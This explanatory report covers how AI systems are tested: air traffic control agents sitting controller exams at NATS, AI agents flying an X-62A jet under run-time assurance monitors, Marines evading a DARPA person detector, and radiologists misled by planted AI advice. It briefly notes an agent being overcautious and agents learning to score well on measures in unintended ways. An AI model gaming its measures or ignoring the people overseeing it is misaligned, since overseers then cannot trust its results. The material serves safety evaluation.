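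Critics object that the manufacturer chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and writes the argument. AAMVA wants independent third parties to review safety cases. It also wants manufacturers to publish summaries and update the cases with operating data. The January draft required an independent review, but the Alliance points out that it didn't specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance would allow reviewers from a separate part of the company, which would protect trade secrets, but the manufacturer would still employ them.

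The Alliance supported adoption of the rules but has its own objections. Manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the draft gave no guidance on how many scenarios are enough, whereas California at least sets a minimum mileage. The Alliance also says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft. It would rather have American regulators set clear requirements and concentrate on monitoring and enforcement after release.

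Operating experience is the most realistic evidence, and it doesn't depend on a predefined list of scenarios. But people on the road bear the risk while the manufacturer collects this evidence, and Kalra and Paddock's figures show how long it takes to learn anything about deaths. These are good reasons to require a safety case before release and to treat it as provisional afterwards. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, similarly describes the rules as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

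The shortage of skilled assessors is harder to address. In the illustration, the assessor found the gap only by thinking of wheelchairs. A less experienced assessor might have approved the same document, and under UN Regulation No. 185 other countries would then have recognised the approval. The UN working party has drafted guidance on evidence and set up workshops where authorities and manufacturers can compare interpretations. These should help, but assessors will still need experience of reading safety cases.

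Newer driving systems may be even harder to assess. Japan has asked the negotiators to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. It warns that it is hard to see how these systems reach their decisions, to reproduce those decisions, and to trace their cause after an accident. A manufacturer may be unable to show separately that such a car detected a pedestrian and predicted her path, and would have to rely more on showing that it stopped. Japan proposes to identify the problems first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

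## Expert examiners: testing air traffic control agents at NATS

The UN rules for automated driving depend on skilled assessors, who are in short supply. Air traffic control already has such assessors, because trainee controllers must pass practical exams in a simulator. In January 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues from the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute published a way to give software agents the same exams. The agents are programs that decide which instructions to give simulated aircraft. The researchers call their method Machine Basic Training in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026).

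Engineers have tried to automate controllers' decisions for over fifty years. Carvell and colleagues blame the slow progress largely on researchers simplifying the task to suit their methods. An agent can then do well on a problem that controllers don't actually face.

### The course and the exam

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic. They direct simulated aircraft through a fictional block of airspace called Medway in about 30 practice exercises of increasing difficulty. The course follows training objectives set by British law, and practical exercises can measure 39 of them. The project team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what to require of the agents.

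The agents work in a digital twin, a computer model of the airspace, the aircraft and the wind. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers can follow an agent's work on a display like the ones they use on duty, replay it, or take over an aircraft.

Instructors grade human trainees on six competencies but agents on only four: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They leave out communication because the agents send instructions as computer commands instead of speaking to pilots. They also leave out "human factors", which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake.

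Agents can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the team holds back the exam exercises as a hidden test. An exam consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale:

- Fully achieved
- Mostly achieved, with some minor errors
- Partly achieved, with significant errors and cause for concern
- Not achieved, with major errors or a lack of technique

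A separate certified assessor then reads the reports and gives each competency a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated mistake seldom fails a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency.

### The results

Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the aircraft's planned routes and heights to find safe, efficient paths. Only Hawk retook the exam, in August 2025, after its developers had revised the agent.

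| Competency | What examiners look for | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and would do so without further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Instructions are effective and well timed | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Plans allow for future traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
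| Coordination | Aircraft leave at the place and height agreed with the next sector | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. The instructors were less happy with its controlling, because it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches.

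The written reports were more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit heights, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor added that Hawk had not tried to make that aircraft circle while it lost height. A program could have counted the missed heights but would not have suggested the remedy. The developers changed Hawk to give more priority to exit heights, spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right height.

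Some of that improvement may be specific to the exam. The paper describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same ones twice. Its developers had also read detailed reports on the first attempt. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how well the changes carry over to other traffic.

### Separation kept but not ensured

Neither agent let two aircraft get closer than the minimum distance in the runs that the safety comments describe. But the assessor recorded that Hawk gave one unsafe clearance (an instruction to a pilot, such as to climb or turn) and failed to ensure separation six times. The paper doesn't say which of Hawk's two exams this comment refers to. The comments on Falcon also describe several situations in which it had not ensured safety.

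The college teaches controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions followed. Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 33,000 feet, and aircraft B is at 29,000 feet and needs to reach 37,000. Their paths cross, and in four minutes they will come within 5 nautical miles of each other for just under a minute.

An agent could clear B to climb straight to 37,000 feet. If B starts immediately and climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it gets there in four minutes and passes 4,000 feet above A. But suppose the pilot starts a minute late and the heavily loaded aircraft climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute. After four minutes, B is at 32,000 feet, 1,000 feet below A and still climbing. Half a minute later, the gap is 500 feet. The agent could order B to stop climbing, but only if it detects the conflict in time and the radio works.

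A controller trained at the college might clear B only to 32,000 feet, wait until the two aircraft have passed each other, and then clear B to 37,000. B then stays at least 1,000 feet below A even if it climbs slowly or the radio fails.

When nothing goes wrong, both plans keep the aircraft apart, so both score perfectly on a count of separation losses. The digital twin also measures fuel use and inefficiency, and the riskier plan would probably do better on both because B doesn't have to level off during its climb. An agent trained only on these measures could learn to choose the riskier plan.

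The exam simulator makes a simple count even less informative. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), the college's simulations leave out the uncertainty in how real aircraft perform. A plan that relies on every aircraft climbing as expected will therefore usually work in the exam.

### How far instructors agree

The grades would be of little use if instructors disagreed widely, so the team replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. Carvell and colleagues report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

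Spearman's rho compares two instructors by ranking the runs in the order of each one's grades. If d is the difference between the two ranks for a run and n is the number of runs, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for opposite rankings. If two instructors' rankings of four runs differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.8. The 0.59 is the average rho over pairs of instructors.

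Kendall's W compares all the instructors at once. It adds up the ranks that each run receives and measures how widely the totals spread. If everyone agrees, the best run gets a very low total and the worst a very high one, but if the rankings are random, the totals are close together. With m instructors, and S as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

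Kendall's W is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. When the same m instructors rank every run, the mean rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For seven instructors and a W of 0.64, the mean rho is 0.58, so the two statistics express almost the same finding.

The team also shuffled the scores at random many times, and the shuffled data showed far less agreement, so the instructors were responding to real differences between the runs. Any one grade is still fairly imprecise. If grades followed a bell curve without ties, a rho of 0.59 would mean that two instructors agreed on which of two runs was better about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A change from "mostly" to "fully achieved" on one run could easily be due to a different instructor grading it.

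Averaging several instructors' grades would make them more reliable. By the standard formula for combining raters, the averages of two panels of three instructors would correlate at about 0.81. In the real exam, one instructor grades each run, and an assessor weighs the written evidence from all three. That should correct some odd grades, but the study tested agreement between instructors, not whether another assessor would reach the same final verdict.

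Instructors were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading people. This is reassuring, because they might have struggled to apply a human standard to unfamiliar behaviour. But they teach the same methods at the same college, so they could all overlook the same problem.

An early mistake may also affect how an examiner sees the rest of a run. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. One controller said that after an agent fails to act early on a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative". That may be a sensible response to evidence of poor technique, but it could also make an examiner judge later, unrelated decisions too harshly.

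### Does the digital twin match the college simulator?

The exam exercises contain designed conflicts between aircraft. If the digital twin moved an aircraft a few miles off its proper path, it could remove one of these conflicts or create a new one. The team therefore took recordings of trainees using the college simulator, gave the twin the same instructions at the same times, and compared where the aircraft went in each.

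Across 46 runs of the three exam exercises, the average horizontal error for each exercise was 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles, and the average vertical error was 10 to 37 feet. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the minimum separation. All the aircraft in one exercise stayed within these limits, as did 97.9% and 92.1% in the other two. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand for any effect on the planned conflicts. Pepper and colleagues found that average errors in the 31 practice exercises were also well within the limits.

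These limits are generous, since if two aircraft were each 2.5 miles off in opposite directions, the error in the distance between them could equal the 5-mile minimum. But typical errors were about a tenth of the limit, so the twin seems to reproduce the exam well. The comparison left out aircraft that received types of instruction the twin doesn't support.

The results show only that the twin matches a training simulator, which leaves open whether it matches real flights. The project has a separate model for real airspace, trained on past flights, that varies how aircraft climb and descend. Keane and colleagues set out what evidence they would need to show that the whole twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim to have shown it.

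### Ninety minutes of traffic

Three half-hour runs cover very little of what a controller might face. An agent that completes all three without losing separation could still lose it in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence, by the exact form of the calculation used for California's test miles. Lowering that bound to 1% would require 299 clean runs, and an instructor would have to watch for about 150 hours.

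Examiners partly make up for this by grading an agent's technique. They found seven safety problems in Hawk's 90 minutes of traffic, whereas counting separation losses would have revealed none. Risky clearances happen much more often than the losses they might cause, so a short exam can reveal them. This works only for risks that examiners can recognise.

Automated runs could cover much more traffic. The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so 299 half-hour runs would take roughly three hours. The exercises would have to vary, because rerunning the same three would mostly produce the same results. The twin can generate new exercises with different traffic levels, weather and types of conflict, and examiners could review a sample of the results.

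### A human syllabus for a machine

A licensing syllabus has advantages as a test for machines. It has a legal basis, it predates the agents, and its examiners have years of experience with human candidates. It also lets developers compare very different programs by the same standard. Carvell and colleagues cite earlier studies that gave language models the American medical licensing and bar exams, but those are written tests, while a controller has to manage a situation that keeps changing.

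An exam for people can be short because examiners can assume a lot about the candidate. A trainee who handles two crossing aircraft well will probably handle them just as well if one starts a mile further north, but a program might not, particularly if it has learned its behaviour from data. One objective in the agents' version of the syllabus is to stay focused as traffic levels vary, which is reasonable for a student who may be tired but of little use for assessing software. An exam designed for machines would focus more on small changes to the same situation, faulty data and unusual combinations of events.

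The exam's first candidates also weren't learned systems. Hawk follows written rules, and Falcon optimises towards goals set by its developers. The project has also built agents with reinforcement learning, but *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes tests of that approach with only one or two aircraft in a simple sector. The published exam results therefore don't show whether examiners would catch the intermittent failures typical of learned systems.

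Even a full pass would be only an early step, because a human trainee who passes Area Basic goes on to more advanced training and cannot yet control real traffic. The agents' version is also easier in some respects, because the twin updates their flight records automatically, fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and lets agents send several instructions at once.

### Turning comments into measurements

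Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the examiners' comments into numerical measures and use them to train new agents. Examiners would then watch those agents and judge whether training on the measures had taught them to control traffic well. This step is essential because an agent can learn to score well on a measure in a way its designers never intended. The team also plans to publish an open training sector with its own exercises so that other researchers can use the method.

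Another of the project's agents, Mallard, already checks for the kind of problem that examiners found in Hawk. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard simulates each plan before it acts. It tries different winds and slow responses from pilots, and checks what would happen if the radio failed and aircraft went 15 minutes without new instructions. In the example above, the simulations with a late, slow climb should reveal the danger of clearing B straight to 37,000 feet.

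Mallard is designed for airspace with fixed parallel lanes and has so far resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios. It will take the exam once it is more mature. Because Mallard checks its plans in the project's digital twin, an exam in the same twin could miss errors that come from the twin itself. Keane and colleagues say the project also aims to run a live shadow trial, in which the twin would follow real traffic as it happens.

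Turning safety into a number will be hard because examiners also object to too much caution. In the later sessions, the controllers thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, a speed at which it would take 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles. They also couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. A measure that only rewarded wider gaps between aircraft would make this overcaution worse. Procter and colleagues report that controllers often judged both agents to fall short of good controlling, although these findings are preliminary and include no new exam grades.

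## Test pilots and soldiers: military trials of AI systems

The agents NATS examined followed written rules or optimised towards goals their developers had set, and controlled only simulated aircraft. In December 2022, the US military began letting machine-learning agents fly a real fighter jet with two people aboard.

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2019. ACE used the dogfight, or close-range air combat, to study whether pilots could trust AI. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and went straight to a full-size jet, which saved a year or more.

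### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* describes a typical test. An instructor pilot in the back seat flies to the right height and speed. The person in front, usually an engineer, loads an AI agent from a tablet, and the push of a button gives it control. The pilot can switch the agent off at any time, which returns the jet to its normal F-16 controls. The agent also switches off automatically if it leaves a "safety sandbox" of preset limits. In late 2022, only three people were qualified to sit in the pilot's seat.

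In September 2023, the AI agents then flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, coming within 2,000 feet of the other jet at 1,200 mph. If that was the closing speed and the jets were on a collision course, they would have collided 1.1 seconds later, so a safety pilot has to step in well before they get that close.

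The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler doesn't say how many of the flights were dogfights or how often the automatic limits ended a run. Even if the pilots had not switched off the AI on any of the 21 flights, the long-run rate of flights needing an override could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the software stayed the same, but the team was changing it throughout.

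Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the agents' win-loss ratio for national security reasons and said only that the agents "performed well in general". The head of the Air Force Test Pilot School added that there was no way yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Where flight differed from simulation

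After the first flights, DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, which it didn't describe. Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, gives more detail in *Autonomy for the World*. It expected its agents to win more than 90% of the simulated fights they started on the offensive and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. But in early flights, pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers built the rule into training, and Shield AI says the agents immediately became safer and more precise.

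An agent can win simulated fights with an approach that would alarm a fighter pilot, so a score based on kills may not reveal the problem. The pilots noticed it and could say how to fix it, much as the NATS assessor did with Hawk's missed exit heights. But Shield AI is describing its own product and gives no figures for the improvement.

In 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, then tested at least five of them on the same jet in about six flights against simulated missiles. The magazine Aerospace America reports that the agents mostly flew as expected. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre might be acceptable in a drone. The engineers could tell from the crew's discomfort that the agent had found an unusual solution, but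 not whether the solution was bad.

The X-62A also leaves out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the jet did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, or uncooperative adversaries. An agent given clean data on its opponent's position can fly well without showing that it could find the opponent. The Air Force has been addressing part of this problem with upgrades that will let researchers test agents with several types of operational sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

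### How run-time assurance works

The X-62A's automatic limits are a simple form of run-time assurance, in which separate software monitors an AI system and overrides it when necessary. Engineers can't verify everything a neural network might do, but they may be able to verify a much simpler monitor. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, set out how this could work in a planned test where a network flies a jet into formation beside another aircraft:

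1. The network proposes a command, such as a steeper bank.
2. The monitor receives the command and the positions of both aircraft, and checks whether the command would break a safety limit.
3. If the command is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the monitor substitutes the closest safe command or switches to a planned escape manoeuvre.
5. A separate monitor watches the jet's speed, angle and other basic measurements, and returns control to the safety pilot if any of them goes out of bounds.

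The cycle then repeats, many times during a flight.

The monitor has to act before the jet reaches a limit. If a jet 500 feet above its minimum altitude is diving steeply, it may be too late for any command to keep it above that minimum. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this by having the computer constantly simulate an escape manoeuvre from the jet's current position. The safety margin, m, is the smallest distance to any limit during that simulated escape, provided the escape ends in a condition the jet can safely maintain. If m is above zero, the jet can still escape without crossing a limit.

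Their system blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. Suppose β is 1 per 1,000 feet. With a margin of 3,000 feet, λ is 0.05 and the pilot has almost full control. At 700 feet, λ is about 0.5. If the pilot is pushing the nose down at 0 g and the escape manoeuvre requires 2 g, the resulting command is about 1 g. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the system has full control.

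Singletary and colleagues tried this on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of the AI. They told the pilot to try to break the limits that the supervising software enforced. In 14 tests over five flights, they set limits on altitude, airspace and g-force, separately and in combination. In the altitude test, the jet stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, although it bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the floor.

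The paper reports complete success, although the jet exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g. The system kept its commands within the limits, but the jet overshot them because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the team's model assumed. An overshoot this small hardly matters at 4 g, but it shows that a mathematical guarantee applies to the model of the aircraft and only approximately to the aircraft itself. The tests didn't cover collisions with other aircraft or show how the system would handle a learned agent, which might push against the limits in ways no pilot would think of.

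### What is left to the safety pilot

A monitor can enforce only the limits that engineers have given it. Hobbs and colleagues identified several problems that their planned test would leave to the safety pilot:

- **Risks that grow with time.** Crossing the other jet's wake for a moment may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. The monitor does not enforce limits of this kind, so the pilot has to decide when to step in.
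- **Unexpected traffic.** If another aircraft comes close, the pilot takes over until it has gone.
- **Faults in the monitor.** If the monitor fails, control returns to the pilot.
- **Wrong information.** The network and both monitors receive the same position reports. An error in those reports could mislead all three, while the pilot can look out of the window.

The pilot also has to catch poor decisions that stay within the limits. The overly aggressive gun approaches were decisions of this kind, unless they brought the jets closer than the minimum separation.

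Safety pilots on these tests have some advantages over the driver in Tempe. They know when each test will start, and they don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, which is when the vigilance decrement is worst. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that high g-forces can disorient a pilot or cause loss of consciousness. A violent manoeuvre could therefore leave the pilot unable to intervene when needed, so the automatic g limits protect the pilot's ability to intervene as well as the aircraft.

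### Marines against a camera

Unlike safety pilots, who are there to prevent failures, soldiers can be asked to cause them. A well-known example comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that developed AI to work alongside infantry. Engineers had trained a detector to recognise people walking, and eight Marines tried to get past it. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes an account of the test, in which the detector missed two Marines who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who disguised himself with fir branches.

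A scripted test would probably not have included any of this, because the people who write a script tend to share the assumptions of the people who collected the training data. Suppose engineers film 10,000 people walking towards a camera, train the detector on 9,000 of the clips and test it on the rest. It might recognise 99% of the people in the test clips, but the test wouldn't show whether it can recognise someone doing somersaults, because none of the clips contain any. The Marines wanted to win, so they had no reason to behave like the people in the clips and looked for whatever the detector would miss.

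The story is poorly documented, however. It comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which attributes it to someone called Phil. This is probably Phil Root, whom DARPA (2019) names as the manager of Squad X. If so, he had first-hand knowledge of the programme, but the story is still one person's recollection, not a test report. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) also relies on the book, so the press coverage doesn't corroborate the story.

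This matters less for finding faults than for measuring performance. One success with a cardboard box is enough reason for engineers to test boxes, and they can easily check whether the trick works. But they can't learn from the anecdote how often the detector failed, or how many other tricks the Marines tried without success.

The trial also seems to have tested the detector alone. A sentry beside it would presumably have heard the giggling. A squad using the detector might therefore have caught the Marines, unless its members had stopped keeping watch because they trusted the machine. Only a test of the soldiers and the detector together could show which is more likely.

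### What US guidance asks for

The Pentagon's guidance now includes tests of people and AI together. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four testing frameworks in May 2024, covering AI models, their integration into larger systems, human-systems integration and operational use. Human-systems integration testing checks whether the AI helps people understand their situation, make informed decisions and carry out their missions, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). Operational testing puts the system through representative missions against "realistic adversaries", which is a good reason to let the people playing those adversaries try unexpected tactics, such as hiding under boxes to avoid detection.

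The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook says testers should be involved from the start of development and should examine how people and the AI work together. If testers discover late that operators misunderstand a system, the developers may have to redesign it at great expense. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It warns that with such systems, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, build and test them. It recommends run-time assurance and adversarial testing, but acknowledges that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet "comprehensive or mature".

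Trust, for example, is difficult to measure. The goal in the guidance is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system when they should and not otherwise. Suppose an operator accepts 95% of an AI's correct advice and 90% of its incorrect advice. She might report on a questionnaire that she trusts the AI, and her results will look good if the AI is usually right, but she can barely tell good advice from bad. To find this out, testers need enough cases where the AI is wrong, and they may have to plant some.

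The operator's workload matters too, because someone with nothing else to do can check every suggestion. ACE took this into account in a separate set of flights that studied trust. Pilots in small training jets managed a wider battle while an AI handled the dogfight, and cockpit sensors measured their physical responses for signs of whether they trusted it. This is closer to how the military might use such an AI than having a pilot only watch it. However, a racing heart could indicate distrust, hard work or a tight turn, so researchers also need to record what the pilots do.

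The February guidebook warns that rapid changes to a system also make it harder to generalise from earlier tests. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62A team could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. The aircraft's safety limits protect the crew from a bad update, but the team still has to repeat earlier tests to find out whether the agent has become worse at something else. The September guidebook recommends continuous testing, including after the military has accepted a system.

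In 2023 the National Academies recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior official for AI testing who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have the resources and authority to make changes throughout the service. The frameworks and guidebooks have since given test teams much more advice on methods, but they don't provide that authority. The September guidebook states that it is not a directive and leaves out organisational responsibilities. A test team can cite the guidebook when asking for a week of adversarial testing, but a commander with a deadline can still refuse.

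### Changing the human's role

Guidance that calls for testing people and AI together doesn't specify how they should share the work. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, compared ways of sharing it in a simulated minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and a person or an AI decides whether it looks clear. One of them then picks a route for a ground vehicle, and the process repeats until the vehicle arrives. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, with accuracy that varies a lot between types of terrain.

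In one arrangement, the person and the AI each classify the terrain they are better at. In another, the AI classifies every road and a person must approve its decisions. In a third, the person classifies the roads, but the AI overrules them if it disagrees and is at least 10 percentage points more confident. Singh and Szajnfarber varied the map, the terrain and the density of mines, then measured how long the journey took and how many mines the vehicle hit.

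The arrangement, the surroundings and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. The interaction means that the best arrangement depends on the surroundings. For example, enlarging the map considerably changed how some arrangements performed relative to others, even though the density of mines and the accuracy of the person and the AI stayed the same. The combined systems also didn't always perform between the levels of the person alone and the AI alone, so testers who evaluated each separately could misjudge how they would perform together.

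This study used simulated people instead of real soldiers. They followed rules, such as trusting the AI a little more after each correct decision and much less after hitting a mine. The rules are plausible, but real soldiers might behave differently. Researchers can also keep adding simulation runs until even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The sizes of the differences would be more informative, but the presentation describes them mostly in words. The study is a good reason to test more than one arrangement with real users, but commanders can't rely on it to choose between them.

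### Expert crews and ordinary users

The X-62A flights can be criticised because a few trials with highly trained crews reveal little about how a system would perform in ordinary use. Test pilots know that the software is experimental, have practised recovering the jet, and can discuss each flight with the engineers afterwards. Few eventual users will have any of these advantages. Small trials can also miss errors that only some operators would make. If one operator in ten would misread a warning light, three randomly chosen operators would have a 73% chance of all reading it correctly. With thirty operators, the chance falls to about 4%.

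I think the objection is right about how often ordinary users would make mistakes and how well they would work with the AI. It is weaker when the aim is to find faults in the AI itself. Recognising a bad gun approach, for instance, takes a fighter pilot, and putting an average pilot in the first jet that a neural network has ever flown in a dogfight would be reckless. Expert crews are right for the early flights, as long as nobody uses their results to predict everyday performance.

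Expertise can also hide problems. A skilled pilot may correct for a confusing display without noticing, and then report that the display works well. The best protection is to bring in ordinary operators once the system is safe enough, and have them do the same tasks without an engineer beside them. They can start in a simulator if the real task is too dangerous. Testers who play adversaries may not need expertise in AI at all, since the Marines defeated the system with a cardboard box when they were free to behave unexpectedly.

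## Clinicians using AI: testing the person and the system together

US military guidance calls for testing people and AI together, but few results of such tests have been published. Medicine has many more published results, because most medical AI advises a clinician who makes the final decision, and medical researchers already had long experience running trials.

A model's accuracy doesn't predict how well it will work with a clinician. Suppose an AI finds 90 of the 100 cancers in a set of stored mammograms, and a radiologist finds 80. Together they could find all 100 if they miss different cancers, but at most 90 if the radiologist misses the same ten as the AI. A radiologist who ignores the AI will still find 80, and one who reports only the cancers that both of them see could find as few as 70. These figures assume that the clinic's images are as good as the stored ones.

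### Three designs

| Design | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Clinicians judge the same stored cases with and without AI | Changes in accuracy, and responses to wrong advice if researchers plant some | Poor images, delays, time pressure and effects on patients |
| Field study | Researchers watch and interview staff who use the system at work | Practical problems that nobody thought to test | Whether patients do better than they would without AI, if there is no comparison group |
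| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' care involves AI | Differences in detection, workload and health | The reasons for those differences, and harms too rare for the size of the trial |

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of the first kind on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nine ophthalmologists each graded 1,804 photographs of the retina with help from a model's predictions and maps explaining those predictions.

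Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than clinicians see in practice. Radiologists find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women at a routine breast screening, so a study of 1,000 ordinary mammograms would have too few cancers to show much about how often radiologists miss them. Including more cancer cases solves that problem but may make radiologists more alert than they would be at work.

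### What the Thai clinics revealed

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment before an ophthalmologist reviewed the images. Their ability to assess the photographs varied, which was one reason to give them an AI.

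The system was meant to reject photographs that were too poor to grade reliably, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken for screening. In a bright room the pupil shrinks, less light reaches the retina and the photograph comes out dark. Patients whose photographs were rejected could have to travel to see a specialist, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye.

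The clinics also had to upload each image over a slow internet connection. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study that accompanied the rollout, because a referral might mean an unnecessary trip to a distant hospital.

None of this would affect an accuracy score calculated from gradable images. If a system correctly grades 90% of the images it accepts but rejects 21% of all images, it gives a correct answer for only 71% of the total. Beede and colleagues studied an early system, and later cameras, models and connections may cause fewer problems. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether the system left patients better or worse off. But a reader study would have missed almost all the problems they found, most of which engineers could fix.

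### Planting wrong suggestions

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over one's own judgement, can lead a clinician to accept a wrong suggestion or miss something because the system didn't flag it. Automation complacency, which can affect safety drivers, concerns how closely people monitor a system rather than how they treat its advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured automation bias by giving radiologists wrong advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a "purported" AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to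 trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated from the other columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did that well. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the chance of a correct answer when the suggestion was wrong.

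The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm automation bias does in practice, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong about 30% of mammograms. Choosing the wrong category is also less serious than missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the results don't show how the same radiologists would have done without one.

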